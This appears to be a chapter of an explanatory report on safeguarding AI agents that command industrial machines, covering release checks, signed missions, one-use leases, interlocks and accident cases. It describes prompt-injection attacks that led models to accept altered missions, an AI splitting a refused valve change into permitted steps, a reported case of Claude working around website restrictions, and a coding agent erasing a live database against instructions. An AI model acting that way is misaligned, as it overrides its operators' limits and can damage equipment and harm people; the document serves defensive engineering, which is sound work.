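A faster model would help with this, but even an instant answer could be wrong if the information was out of date before the model started. For example, a maintenance crew may have removed a pump that the plant's database still lists as available, or swapped two valves without correcting the drawing.

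Fresh measurements also can't improve a decision that has already been made. In *SlowLab* (Feng, 2026), three low-cost language models each ran year-long growing experiments in four simulated greenhouse compartments, across 48 sites. The models chose the climate settings, the planting dates, and which measurements to read while the crops grew. They ran the compartments in two synchronized batches, so nothing they measured during the season changed what they planted. Staggering the plantings would have let them use results from an early crop to plan a later one.

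The agents' final recommendations were about as good as a standard grower's setting and clearly worse than those of a conventional optimization method that started from that setting. Feng then gave the evidence the agents had collected to other methods, whose recommendations weren't significantly better. This suggests that the agents' main weakness was choosing experiments rather than interpreting the results.

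### Goals that leave something out

The heater experiment also shows how a goal can be incomplete. Two heaters average 40°C when both are at 40°C, but also when one is at 60°C and the other is at 20°C. The person who wrote the goal presumably didn't want one heater to overheat, but the formula (T₁ + T₂)/2 doesn't rule that out, so an AI could hit the target exactly and still ruin the equipment.

*From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in AI systems that control machines, notes that a harmless-sounding instruction can overload the joints of a robot arm. "Put the box on the top shelf" leaves out the box's weight, so a filter that checks only the wording would pass it whether the box weighs 2 kilograms or 40. The survey argues that a model has to recognize the physical risk in the scene as well as refuse openly dangerous requests.

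Sometimes the AI understands the goal, but a restriction blocks the direct way to reach it. Suppose V-101 is shut, the AI's target is 40% open, and the release check refuses any single change of more than 10 percentage points. Four changes of 10 points within a few seconds would obey the rule but defeat its purpose, which is to let the flow settle after each change. This can happen without any intent to deceive, since the AI received only a target and a refusal without a reason. Joo and Kim's check on the Korean air-handling plant prevented this by also limiting the hourly and total change.

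Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its model Claude had sometimes worked around restrictions on real websites instead of stopping. No comparable case of an AI at a working plant seems to be public. People do work around restrictions on physical equipment, as the operator at Formosa Plastics apparently did with the reactor's interlock. An AI could try many more variations of a refused command than a person could in the same time, so a plant shouldn't treat repeated refusals as harmless.

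### Text that contains orders

In prompt injection, instructions hidden in material an AI reads lead it to act against its operator's wishes. Industrial sites have many documents and records that could carry such instructions, including contractors' comments in work orders, suppliers' manuals, and operators' notes on alarms. A PLC is unaffected because it reads only certain values from fixed places in memory. A language model receives the operator's request and the contents of the document as one sequence of text, with no firm boundary between them.

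Even text that isn't malicious can lead the AI to propose a wrong action. An instruction in an old alarm note to keep a pump at full speed may have been good advice last winter, but if the AI treats it as a current order, the result is the same as if an attacker had written it.

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) studies changes that are physically harmless but unauthorized. In one example, a hospital robot carrying medicine to Nurse Station 101 reads a printed notice redirecting deliveries to Station 103 and changes its plan. The new route is free of collisions and within the speed limit, but the medicine goes to the wrong nurses.

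The researchers gave two language models a mission, along with text from an untrusted source that urged a change to the mission. The six kinds of change included a different destination, a different object, a larger area and a higher numerical limit. The text followed a fixed template in half the trials, and in the other half a second copy of the model rewrote the text after seeing the first copy's answer. The table shows how often each model proposed an action that violated the mission.

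| | Fixed text | Rewritten text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50 of 60 | 36 of 60 |

The 240 trials produced 109 violations in total. Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, complied with the change in 72% of its trials, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 19%. Rewriting the text made the attack more elaborate but made Qwen less likely to comply.

The models also failed in different ways. With the fixed text, Qwen accepted five of the six kinds of change in every trial. Claude rejected nearly every change except a change of object, which it accepted in all ten trials, and swapped objects accounted for 17 of its 23 violations overall. A buyer who tested Claude only with false destinations in the fixed text would have seen no failures in ten trials, and might have used it to sort medicine even though it often accepted swapped objects. Neither model ever adopted an ability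 that the mission didn't include.

AuthGuard-R is a release check that rejected all 109 actions. Before the robot starts, the operator confirms and digitally signs a mission that lists the permitted actions, objects, places and limits. The check compares every proposed action with that list. It also tracks the source of each piece of information, and only an operator or supervisor can set the destination. Text seen by the robot's camera can influence what the model proposes but can't change the signed mission. The check therefore doesn't have to recognize an attack or judge how persuasive the text was.

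A check could also score 109 out of 109 by refusing everything. Chepuri and Srivastava tested for this with a separate set of 18 hand-made actions, 11 unauthorized and 7 legitimate. AuthGuard-R together with a physical-safety check blocked all 11 and allowed all 7. The physical-safety check alone allowed all 18, as expected, because the researchers had designed the unauthorized actions to be physically acceptable. Seven legitimate actions are too few to show how often the check would block legitimate actions in normal work.

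The perfect score is also weaker evidence of reliability than a similar score for an AI model would be, because the check applies the same fixed rules every time. The check's main weakness is errors in the list. In an early trial with Claude, it wrongly allowed the robot to return to base. The researchers had meant to allow this only when the battery was low, but they had left that condition out of the mission. Once they added it, the check blocked the same action.

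The trials stopped at the proposed action, so no robot moved, even in simulation. The researchers left tests with a full simulator and with ROS 2, a widely used set of robot software, to later work. Those tests matter because the check depends on knowing where the robot is. If the positioning system reports Room 101 while the robot is in Room 103, the check can approve an action that is right for Room 101 but would take place in Room 103.

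### How current models score

Early safety tests for language models mostly used written questions. SafetyBench, for instance, consists of multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English. A model can do well on such questions without being able to tell from a picture that a pan is about to boil over.

*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026), one of the newest tests of physical safety, checks whether a model both understands a hazard and makes a safe decision. It has 1,092 tasks based on a single moment and 540 that follow a longer series of events. The best model tested, Claude Opus 5.5, got the complete decision right in 56.1% of the single-moment tasks and 61.5% of the longer ones.

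Those scores are low for one of the strongest models of late 2026, but they aren't accident rates. An incomplete answer may be harmless, and benchmark designers choose hazardous situations, while most moments in a warehouse aren't hazardous. Still, with scores this low, the model's own judgment can't be the only protection. Cui and colleagues also assembled 40,000 training examples aimed at these weaknesses, so later models may well score higher.

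Safety scores from simulation may not transfer to real robots either, as *From bits to atoms* warns. Friction, worn parts and poor lighting are hard to simulate well. Making physical tests easier to repeat can help narrow the gap between simulated and real results. In *Inspect Robots*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) released free software that sets up, runs and stops such tests, and used it on six robot controllers built on leading language models. People downloaded the software nearly 100,000 times in three months, which suggests that many developers are now connecting these models to robots.

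### What a better model would fix

A useful test for any bad proposal is whether a careful engineer with the same information would have made the same mistake. An engineer would have included heat loss in the heater calculation, and newer models are likely to do so too, or to write and run a short simulation. Better models should also answer faster, follow instructions more reliably and spot more hazards in a scene.

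Prompt injection is only partly this kind of error. The gap between Qwen and Claude shows that the choice of model makes a large difference, but Claude still accepted about one change in five. It is harder to predict how well a more capable model will follow restrictions, because it may better understand why a limit exists but may also find more ways around it.

Without another reading for comparison, an engineer couldn't tell that a humidity sensor had drifted. Nor could an engineer working only from a drawing tell that the crew had swapped two valves and nobody had updated it. A better model may detect an inconsistency and request another measurement, which helps, but someone still has to install the sensor or walk over to the valve.

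Suppose that 12 of every 1,000 proposals are wrong, 10 because of poor reasoning and 2 because of false information. A model that makes a tenth as many reasoning errors reduces the total to 3. Cutting reasoning errors tenfold again reduces it only to 2.1, because nearly all the remaining errors are caused by false information from the plant's sensors and records.

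## Tying permission to one action until the movement ends

AuthGuard-R's signed mission lists what a robot may do during a job, but the list can still be too loose. If a mission lets an AI set valve V-101 anywhere up to 60% open, the AI may choose 40% at 10 a.m., when the tank is half full, and again at 2 p.m., when it is nearly full. The supervisor has permitted both actions, even if they only considered the conditions that morning.

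A narrower permission covers one action, under the conditions the approver had in mind, and ends when the movement does.

### What a login leaves open

Control systems usually check a login and its role to decide who may send a command. Suppose a supervisor agrees that valve V-101 should go to 40%, and the AI sends the command through a login that may operate every valve around the tank. The system accepts it, but would also accept 80%, or 40% on V-102, or the agreed command four hours late, because the login establishes only who is connected.

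Das (2026) bases a whole design on this point in *A Setpoint Write Is Not Actuation*, a working draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body. The draft is one independent inventor's proposal and expires in February 2027. It describes how a plant might run a pilot but doesn't report one. Its list of failures is still useful. In one, someone approves 8.0 bar and the system sends 18.0. In another, a work permit expires while the command is waiting in a queue. Das adds that a change ticket doesn't prevent such failures, because it approves a kind of work and not a particular command.

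An overly broad credential also contributed to an earlier accident like the one at PocketOS. In July 2025 a coding agent on the Replit platform erased a live database, although its user had repeatedly told it to change nothing. Those instructions were only text, which the model could ignore. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides on AI agents, notes that the same credential worked for both the development and the live systems.

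For the V-101 command, a narrow permission would have to name at least seven things.

| What the permission names | For V-101 | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Set the valve's position | The same permission serves to bypass an interlock |
| Target | V-101 | The command opens V-102 |
| Value and units | 40% open | The AI sends 80% |
| Plant state | Level below 60%, remote control on, no maintenance lock | The valve opens while a fitter is working on it |
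| Issuer | The shift supervisor | Nobody entitled to decide has agreed |
| Expiry | 10:05 | A delayed command opens the valve at 14:00 |
| Single use | One release | A copy of the command runs again |

Single use matters because a duplicate command can have unintended effects. Setting a valve to 40% twice in a row changes nothing, but if an operator closes the valve in between, the duplicate opens it again. If the command is to add 10 liters of a chemical, the duplicate doubles the dose.

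According to the UT Austin slides, an approval should cover "one exact effect", never a goal, because an AI can pursue a goal in many ways the approver has not considered. "Keep the tank from running dry" is a goal, so it would not be a valid entry in the first row.

To prevent anyone from altering the details after approval, software can compute a hash of them, a short code that changes completely if any character of the original changes. The issuer protects the hash with a secret key. Just before release, the check computes the hash of the actual command and compares the two hashes. A command for 18.0 bar then can't use a permission for 8.0 bar. But 1.5 bar and 150 kilopascals produce different hashes even though they are the same pressure, so Das wants the software to convert every value to an agreed form and unit before hashing.

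### Permits, two-step commands and inhibits

Industry has long used narrow permissions, mostly for people. Before a maintenance crew opens a pipe or welds near fuel, it often needs a permit to work. *Permits to work* (2025), from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, describes a documented procedure that authorizes certain people to do specific work within a set time, and sets out the precautions. The person who issued the permit must declare the equipment ready for normal use before it goes back into service.

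According to Healthy Working Lives' *Permit to work*, people sign the permit when they accept its conditions, when the work runs over time, when they hand the equipment back and when they cancel the permit. The consultancy Avensure advises that suspended work shouldn't restart until the issuer has confirmed that restarting is safe and has renewed or replaced the permit.

However, a paper permit can't physically keep a valve shut. HSE's *Permit to Work Systems* lists the ways that permits contribute to major accidents, including the wrong type of permit, wrong information about the job and failure to isolate the equipment as the permit required. It also cites a case in which an employee knowingly ignored the permit system to help an operator. Nobody had assessed the breathing line, and the operator inhaled nitrogen instead of air. Unlike a paper permit, a release check can block a command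 that doesn't match the permission. Permits are also too broad for single commands, since one permit may cover a day's work on a whole pump. Das's draft treats the permit as one of the conditions to check before each command.

Power grids use a two-step procedure that is closer to the level of a single command. WinCC OA's *IEC 61850 Control Model*, a control software manual, explains that this substation standard requires a defined operation to move a protection device's switch, so just writing the desired position is not enough. One option is select-before-operate. Schneider Electric's *Configure the Common IEC 60870-5 Point Control Properties* describes the sequence for a related protocol. The control center sends a select command and waits for the remote device to confirm that it is ready before sending the execute command.

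In DNP3, another protocol that utilities use, the selection expires. AVEVA's *SELECT and OPERATE* (2021) explains that the remote device sets a time limit for the operate command, which must be the next request, and that each device can handle only one such sequence at a time. Because the selection names a target and leads to one operation, it protects well against a garbled message or a click on the wrong breaker, but it doesn't establish that anyone approved the operation. An AI that can send the select command can send the operate command a moment later. Das would require the operate command to carry a current permission for the selected point and value.

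Spacecraft engineers guard the most dangerous commands with several barriers. An inhibit is a device that physically interrupts the path between an energy source and a hazardous function, such as an open switch between a battery and a heater. In its safety requirements for equipment on the International Space Station, NASA calls a hazard critical if it could cause, for example, a non-disabling injury, and catastrophic if it could kill someone or destroy the station. A critical hazard requires two controls so that no single failure or operator error can cause it, and a catastrophic hazard requires three so that no combination of two can. For radio transmitters, the document specifies these controls as at least two or three independent inhibits. NASA (2023) recommends the same protection against two faults for circuits that fire explosive charges on crewed spacecraft.

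The independence of inhibits matters more than their number. If each of three inhibits has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during a mission, and they fail independently, the chance of losing all three is 1 in a billion. If one command can lift all three, the chance is at least as high as the chance that the command is sent by mistake. For this reason, NASA's requirements count three inhibits as one if a single timer lifts them all. By the same logic, three valves in a row provide only one barrier against an AI's mistakes if that AI can open all three.

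Under the station's rules, therefore, no single command may cause a hazard, and a string of commands sent together may remove at most one inhibit. Equipment that takes hazardous commands over the station's local network must also reject a recorded command that someone plays back later. NASA's *SWE-134*, a rule for safety-critical software, also requires the software to check preconditions before executing a hazardous command and to reject commands that arrive in a dangerous order. An operator must take at least two independent actions to override the software.

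### The excavator's one-use lease

Heydari Shahna and colleagues combine several of these ideas for their simulated excavator. The operator issues a mission contract rather than approving every movement. The contract lists the dump sites, the permitted skills and the numerical limits, and she can close a site at any time. Software then creates a narrow permission for each movement, which the researchers call a lease.

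1. The language model proposes an action, and conventional software turns it into an exact motion.
2. A gateway, which is the release check in this design, verifies that the contract allows the action. A separate component checks the physics of the motion.
3. The gateway issues a lease containing hashes of the action, the generated motion, the excavator's state and the contract, plus an expiry time and a number that the gateway never reuses. A secret key protects the lease from changes.
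4. Just before release, the gateway compares the hashes, looks up whether the operator's permission still stands, and checks that the measured joint positions are close to the start of the motion.
5. If everything passes, the gateway marks the lease as used and releases the motion.
6. While the excavator moves, a monitor checks every 10 milliseconds that the permission still stands and that the joints are following the motion. If either check fails, the monitor requests a stop, and the excavator needs a new lease before it can continue.

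Including the exact motion in the lease prevents an attacker from swapping one permitted action for another, which a list of permitted actions would not. In one test, the operator's contract allowed dumping at two places. The approval was for the first, but the attacker attached a motion that led to the second. The motion passed checks of the contract's limits and of the physics, since each place was acceptable by itself. The gateway rejected the motion because its hash didn't match the lease, and the excavator then made the approved dump.

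### The site that closed after approval

Some time always passes between a check and the act it permits, and the facts can change in between. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. A driver faces the same problem when she looks over her shoulder, sees an empty lane, and changes lanes two seconds later.

In the excavator simulation, the machine held a full bucket while the gateway validated the command to dump it. The operator closed the site half a second later, about half a second before the command was due for release. Three simpler methods let the command through, and the full load landed in the closed site. The first checked only the physics, and the second also checked the format and the mission limits. The third made every check at validation, but at release it verified only that the lease was genuine, unexpired and unused. The full method looked up the operator's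 current decision, refused the command and held the load until the site reopened.

Two of the simpler checks did run again at release, but that made no difference because neither tested whether the operator had withdrawn permission.

Permission could also be withdrawn in the fraction of a millisecond between the last check and the release of the command. The gateway prevents this by locking the record of permissions while it checks permission and releases the command. If the operator closes the site before the lock, the gateway refuses the command. If she closes it afterward, the monitor detects the closure within 10 milliseconds of the change entering the record.

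The researchers also ran a larger test at the level of commands, without soil or a moving machine, using 552 attacks and 120 legitimate requests. The full method released no unauthorized command and refused no legitimate one. The check that verified only the lease at release let through 120 attacks, and the physics check, as before, let through 504. The 120 were all 24 variants of five kinds of attack, each of which exploited a change after validation, such as a withdrawn permission or a substituted target.

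The result of zero out of 552 is weaker evidence than it appears because the rules are fixed, as with AuthGuard-R's perfect score. The attacks were variants of only 23 kinds, so the result is closer to passing 23 tests than 552. In a harder test, attackers saw each decision and the reason for it, then adjusted their next attempt. They never succeeded in 5,120 attempts against the full method, but in every campaign they beat every other version except one that required an exact match.

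The researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time and found that each part stopped attacks that the others missed. Removing the check that information was fresh let 72 attacks succeed, and removing the check for withdrawn permission let 48 succeed.

Other checks can stop some attacks without a lease. When two small language models received misleading instructions with no check in place, 29 or 30 of every 30 attacked prompts led to an unauthorized command. Checking the format and mission limits, along with the physics check, was enough to stop them all because the commands broke the mission's limits from the start. The lease adds protection when a command is acceptable at first but something changes later, so a plant that releases commands within milliseconds of checking them would gain less from it than one where commands wait in queues.

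### Withdrawing permission during the movement

Even a perfect check at release can't detect that the site closes later, while the excavator is swinging. The researchers closed the site at ten different moments, from 0.8 to 17.3 seconds after release, and the dump phase began at 11.3 seconds. A version without the monitor kept going and put up to 1.23 cubic meters into the closed site, the largest load in the study.

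With the monitor, no soil landed in the closed site if the operator closed it before the dump phase. If she closed it during the dump, the largest deposit was 0.33 cubic meters, a reduction of about 73%. The deposit couldn't be zero because some soil was already in the air and a little more left the bucket as the arm slowed. Freezing the target position instead left 0.24 cubic meters, but doing so in mid-swing pushed the swing motor to its limit.

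Permission to fill a tank has the same problem. If valve V-101 takes 1.5 minutes to close and lets through up to 2 cubic meters a minute while closing, up to 3 more cubic meters can enter after someone withdraws the permission. So the permission has to end while the tank still has room for 3 cubic meters.

A setpoint's effect has no natural end. In Das's example, the permission to set a pressure of 8.0 bar expires after five seconds, but this only limits how long the command may wait. Once the controller has the new target, it will hold 8.0 bar for hours or weeks, long after the conditions that justified it have gone. Applying the excavator's idea to a process plant would also require the permission to specify how long the setpoint lasts and what value to return to afterward. Someone would have to check that value in advance, because returning to it is also a physical action.

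It also has to be clear when the action is over. The UT Austin slides recommend recording the preconditions and outcome of every effect in a receipt, and having someone check the receipt against the outside world. This is the software counterpart of handing equipment back under a permit to work. The made-up setpoint changes in the Korean air-handling runs show why the outside check is needed.

### What the simulation left out

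The study tested only a simulated excavator. When the monitor detected that a site had closed, the simulation paused the machine while the software calculated how to stop. The calculation took a median of 142 milliseconds. With the 10 milliseconds for detection, a real excavator, which would not pause, would keep following the old motion for about 0.15 seconds. If a full bucket of 1.23 cubic meters emptied evenly over six seconds, this delay would add about 0.03 cubic meters to the deposit. That is a small amount, but half of the calculations took longer, and the arm would no longer be where the stopping motion was supposed to begin.

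The design also assumes that the operator, the clock, the position sensors and the software that generates the motions are reliable, and that the excavator's base does not move.

The most demanding assumption is that every command goes through the gateway. The researchers excluded attackers with direct access to the actuators. In many plants that access is easy to get, because common industrial protocols such as Modbus accept a write from any computer that can reach the controller. Das calls such a route an open alternate path and says a plant must close it or list it as a known exception. Finding all such routes in an old plant could well take more work than installing the gateway.

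### When an exact match blocks legitimate work

One objection to narrow permissions is that the state of real equipment keeps changing between approval and release. A loaded hydraulic arm sags a little while it waits, and a tank level moves with every pump cycle. If the two states must match exactly, the check will block a lot of legitimate work, and people will start looking for ways around it.

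In the excavator study, the version that required an exact match stopped every attack but also refused 24 of the 120 legitimate requests, because the tool had drifted by 4 millimeters. In the simulated digging, it would have refused all 52 delayed releases because the joints had moved in each one, although the largest drift was only 0.0033 radians, or about 0.2 degrees.

The full method applies the exact match only to what someone decided, meaning the action, the motion and the contract. For what it measures, it allows a tolerance. The software calculates this tolerance, ρ, from the room that the machine has left:

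ρ = m − v·Δt/2

Here m is the smallest distance to any joint or cylinder limit during the motion, expressed as a joint angle. The software checks the motion only at intervals of Δt, so it subtracts from m half the angle the fastest joint could turn in one interval at speed v. If the result is negative, the tolerance ρ is zero. For example, if m is 7 degrees, v is 10 degrees per second and Δt is 0.1 seconds, ρ is 6.5 degrees. In the study, ρ was between 0.096 and 0.115 radians (about 5.5 to 6.6 degrees), at least 29 times the largest drift, and the monitor did not mistakenly stop any of the 208 legitimate movements.

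This loose tolerance keeps the joints within their limits, but it doesn't ensure that the soil lands in the right place. If the swing joint is off by 0.1 radians, a bucket 8 meters from the center of rotation is off by 0.8 meters. No soil landed outside the approved site in the release tests, so the actual errors were evidently small enough. But an operator who closes a site because people are working at its edge would need a tighter tolerance or a wider margin around the boundary.

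In a process plant, the tolerance would be a band of values. Das proposes using a full evaluation to approve a band for certain devices until a set time, then a quick local check to handle each command within that band. According to the draft, the quick check would take well under 1 to 5 milliseconds, which is plausible because the excavator's gateway took a median of 0.5 milliseconds. The fast control loops inside the PLC would keep running without needing permission for each adjustment.

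If people must approve an AI's commands, it is hard to avoid having them approve a band of values instead of each value. An AI that changes a setpoint once a minute sends 1,440 commands a day, too many for anyone to consider each one properly. But the wider the band, the closer it comes to the blanket permission of a login, which it was supposed to replace. A reasonable limit for the band is the worst value whose consequences the approver has worked out.

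Refusing a command whenever the permission is missing or out of date can also be dangerous. Das's draft states that a failed check must never become permission to move anything, and it leaves safety instrumented systems alone, so an emergency trip needs no permission. That doesn't help with an ordinary command that becomes urgent while nobody is available to approve it, as with the floodgates at Braskereidfoss. The UT Austin slides refuse to treat an operator's absence as consent, and allow for an emergency route with stronger identification, extra logging and a later review, but that route still requires a person. For a floodgate, it is better for someone to issue a permission in advance for one action under one condition, such as opening a particular gate if the water passes a particular level. The automatic regulator that the Braskereidfoss investigators recommended would amount to such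 a permission.

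## Configurations that should be blocked

A supervisor can sign a valid permission for a disastrous command, so some commands should fail even when approved. A forbidden configuration is a combination of equipment states, a sequence, or a mode that must never occur, such as acid flowing into a tank of bleach. Software or a mechanical lock can block it regardless of who sent the command.

### When it is already too late

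A block often has to prevent states that inevitably lead to a forbidden configuration, as well as the configuration itself. For example, valve V-101 closes slowly, so its tank can reach a level at which it will overflow even if the valve starts closing immediately.

Supervisory control theory, developed in the 1980s, is a general way to find such states. In *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989), Ramadge and Wonham divide the events in a plant into controllable ones, which the control system can prevent, and uncontrollable ones, such as a machine breaking down. A supervisor, here a program rather than a person, watches the events and disables some of the controllable ones.

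One example is a maze of five rooms with a cat and a mouse, which must never be in the same room. Each animal has its own doors. The supervisor can close all of them except one of the cat's, which connects rooms 1 and 3. If the cat is in room 1 and the mouse is in room 3, the supervisor can't stop the cat from entering the mouse's room, so it must prevent that arrangement as well. In the solution, the mouse stays shut in its starting room whenever the cat has left its own. If the mouse leaves first, the cat stays shut in and the mouse may visit two other rooms.

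The general condition is short:

K̄Σᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K̄

L is the set of all event sequences that the plant can physically produce, and K is the set that the designer wants to allow. K̄ contains the sequences in K and all their beginnings, and Σᵤ is the set of uncontrollable events. Whenever adding an event from Σᵤ to a sequence in K̄ gives a sequence in L, that longer sequence must also be in K̄. Otherwise the designer has to remove sequences from K until this condition holds. Ramadge and Wonham showed that K always has a single largest subset that meets the condition, so the designer can look for the supervisor that forbids as little as possible. That subset may be empty, in which case no supervisor can keep the plant within K.

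Ru, Cabasino and colleagues, in *Supervisor Synthesis for Discrete Event Systems with Arbitrary Forbidden State Specifications* (2008), call a state weakly forbidden if uncontrollable events alone can lead from it to a forbidden one. They give chemical reactions and actuator failures as examples of uncontrollable events, which no supervisor can disable. Software can find weakly forbidden states by tracing these events backward from the forbidden states until it finds no new states.

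### Five kinds of block

Some combinations are dangerous in any order, such as two incompatible chemicals in one tank. Some actions are dangerous only in the wrong sequence, such as lighting a burner before air has cleared leftover gas from the furnace. Others are dangerous only in certain modes, such as running a robot at full speed while a technician stands within reach to teach it a movement, though the same speed is allowed in production. Some actions are blocked unless a condition is proven, so they stay blocked when information is missing. Some blocks cover changes to the protection itself, such as bypassing a trip or raising its limit.

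The hazards in this table are standard in their industries. The last column contains suggestions that each site would adjust after studying its own equipment.

| Configuration | Kind | Harm | Proof required | Who may override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acid routed to a bleach tank | Combination | Toxic gas | Identity of the delivery, position of every valve on the route | Nobody |
| Pump running against a closed outlet | Combination | Overheating, burst casing | Measured flow soon after starting | Maintenance engineer, for a short test |
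| Burner lit before the furnace is purged | Sequence | Explosion | Measured airflow for the full purge time | Nobody |
| Shuttle bus moving with a door open | Combination | A passenger falls out | Door sensor shows closed and locked | Depot technician, with no passengers |
| Warehouse truck moving with a person in its path | No proof | Crushing | A working scanner reports a clear path | Nobody |
| Machine restarting with its guard open | Combination | Amputation | Guard locked, then a reset by a person at the machine | Trained technician, at slow speed |
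| Machine starting with a maintenance lock in place | Mode | Death of the person inside | Every worker has removed their own lock | The person who fitted the lock |
| Robot at full speed in teaching mode | Mode | Blow to the technician | Mode switch on automatic, cell empty | Nobody |
| Breaker closing onto grounded (earthed) equipment | Combination | Short circuit, burns | Grounding switch open, portable grounds removed | Nobody |
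| Disconnect switch opening while current flows | Sequence | Electric arc | The breaker in the same circuit is open | Nobody |
| Generator connecting out of step with the grid | No proof | Broken shaft | Voltage, frequency and phase match | Grid operator, if the grid is dead |
| Both of two redundant trips bypassed | Change to protection | No automatic protection left | The other trip is tested and in service | Nobody |

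Most rules that block a configuration need exceptions. Operators often start a centrifugal pump with its outlet closed to reduce the load on the motor, so a rule against any closed outlet would block normal starts. The rule needs a timer that allows a short period without flow, for example 20 seconds. This allowance shouldn't apply to piston pumps, which can burst a pipe in much less time.

The proof required for the warehouse truck should be "a working scanner reports a clear path" rather than "no person detected", which is also true when the scanner is dirty or unplugged.

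### Two valves that must never be open together

Suppose valve V-201 supplies acid to a vessel and V-202 supplies an alkaline cleaner at another stage of the batch. Both lines enter the vessel through the same short pipe. If both valves are open, the liquids meet in the pipe and react. Each valve takes 8 seconds to open or close and has two position sensors, one that switches on only when the valve is fully closed and one that switches on only when it is fully open.

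The control logic should allow V-202 to open only when V-201's closed sensor is on. Checking that V-201's open sensor is off is not enough, because both sensors are off when V-201 is halfway open.

| V-201's closed sensor | V-201's open sensor | Meaning | May V-202 open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | Closed | Yes, unless V-201 has an order to open |
| Off | Off | Moving, stuck partway or a broken wire | No |
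| Off | On | Open | No |
| On | On | Faulty sensor | No |

A close command in the PLC's memory does not prove that the valve has closed. Suppose the PLC commands V-201 to close and immediately starts opening V-202. If the acid flow drops evenly from 3 liters per second to zero over 8 seconds, 12 liters enter the shared pipe while V-202 is opening. If V-201 jams halfway, the acid keeps flowing until someone notices. Waiting for the closed sensor before opening V-202 adds 8 seconds and prevents both problems.

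The sensor alone isn't enough either. Suppose both valves are closed and an AI sends two open commands a twentieth of a second apart. When the second command arrives, V-201 hasn't started to move and its closed sensor is still on, so V-202 passes the check. A moment later both valves are opening. In the language of the theory, a closed valve with an order to open is already a weakly forbidden partner for V-202. The complete logic for V-202, with a mirror image for V-201, therefore has three parts:

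1. V-202 may open only if V-201's closed sensor is on, its open sensor is off, and it has no order to open. This is the permissive.
2. If V-201's closed sensor switches off while V-202 is open, the PLC closes V-202 and raises an alarm. This is the interlock.
3. If either valve fails to reach its ordered position within 10 seconds, the PLC orders both closed, refuses to open either one and calls a person.

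This logic still fails if a mechanical fault opens V-201 while V-202 is open, because V-202 needs 8 seconds to close. No supervisor can disable a mechanical fault, so in strict theory the only one that guarantees the rule is one that never opens either valve. Engineers normally accept the small remaining risk or change the equipment. For example, they can replace the shared connection with one short pipe that swings between the two supply lines and reaches only one at a time, so the liquids can't meet there even if both valves are open.

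### The light at Three Mile Island

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979, is the classic case of confusing the command sent to a device with the device's actual position. A relief valve opened as designed when the pressure rose but didn't close when the pressure fell, and the reactor lost cooling water through it. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that the valve's indicator light in the control room showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close.

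The President's Commission also reports that the same valve had stuck open a year earlier, and that the plant had installed the light in response. The plant had identified the right failure to watch for but connected the light to the wrong signal. The accident had other causes, including poor training, but the light made it harder for the operators to work out what was happening.

IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, lists the missing position indicator among the root causes and says the close command was an inadequate proxy for the valve's position. Control Global's *What Caused the Three Mile Island Accident?* recommends a switch on the valve itself and an alarm when the switch reading doesn't match the command. The third part of the V-202 logic serves the same purpose.

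### The wrong tank in Atchison

In the two-valve example, the PLC controls both valves. A bad combination is harder to block when part of the route is a hose that a person connects by hand.

On October 21, 2016, a truck arrived with sulfuric acid at the MGPI starch plant in Atchison, Kansas. The CSB's *Key Lessons for Preventing Inadvertent Mixing During Chemical Unloading Operations* (2017) reports that an operator unlocked the cap on the acid line and went back indoors before the driver had connected the hose. The driver attached it to the first unlocked line he saw, which led to a tank of sodium hypochlorite, a concentrated bleach. The two connections were about 18 inches apart, the same size and shape, and unlabeled. The bleach line should also have been locked, but its cap was missing a metal ring that the padlock needed.

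About 4,000 gallons of acid mixed with 5,850 gallons of bleach and produced a cloud containing chlorine. The county told 11,000 people to stay indoors. More than 140 people sought medical attention, and six of them were hospitalized.

The padlocked caps were the only physical barrier against a wrong connection, although the plant had introduced them to protect food from contamination. After unlocking one line, the operator assumed that the driver could connect only to that line, and the driver assumed that an unlocked line must be the right one. An AI that manages deliveries could easily make the same inference from an accurate record that the acid line was unlocked, even though the record wouldn't show where the hose was.

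According to the CSB, the bleach tank was 90% full before the delivery. Its level alarm went off at 7:59 a.m., but it only notified the operators, who were about to flee the gas. An interlock on the tank's level or pressure could have closed the transfer valve without them. This would have limited the release but not prevented it, because the interlock would have acted only after some acid had reached the bleach.

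The plant received five chemicals at the same spot, and the CSB's table marks nine of the ten possible pairs as unsafe. The CSB reports that the company later introduced electronic keys and a fixed sequence for each delivery. The company also stopped using acetic anhydride, which was unsafe with all four of the other chemicals. This cut the number of unsafe pairs to five without any new logic.

### Machines that refuse everyone

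Railways have blocked dangerous commands since the 19th century. In a mechanical signal box, levers move the signals and the points, the movable rails that send a train one way or the other. Notched metal bars connect the levers so that a signaller can't clear a signal unless the points are set for its route. Once the signal is clear, the bars hold those points in place, so nobody can set a conflicting route.

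Later interlockings added a weak electric current in the rails. A train's axles short-circuit it, which shows that the track is occupied and keeps the points locked under the train. A dead battery also interrupts the current, so the system responds as if a train were present and stops traffic. On many railways, computers now request routes automatically, but the interlocking applies the same rules to their requests as to a signaller's.

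Traffic signals in North America have a separate device called a conflict monitor. The controller switches the lights, and the monitor measures the voltage on the wires to the lamps. A card in the monitor lists which signals may be green at the same time, and any other pair counts as a conflict. If two conflicting greens stay on for about half a second, the monitor disconnects the controller and makes the lights flash, usually red. Unlike interlocked railway levers, which prevent a conflicting setting, the monitor acts after the wrong output has appeared. But because it measures the lamp circuits, it also detects conflicts caused by a wiring fault when the controller's command was correct.

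Penkov, Fu and colleagues applied the same principle to an AI in September 2026 (*Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*). A language model wrote recipes for a sputtering system, a vacuum machine that builds mirrors from layers a few nanometers thick. The model could read the machine's state and upload, start or abort a recipe, but its access key didn't let it command individual devices outside a recipe. The control software handled the AI's requests on the same path as those from the operators' panels and enforced the interlocks there, so an interlock that would stop an operator would also stop the equivalent request from the AI.

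This arrangement is easier to maintain than separate rules for the AI. When an engineer corrects an interlock, the correction applies to everyone, and no second list needs updating.

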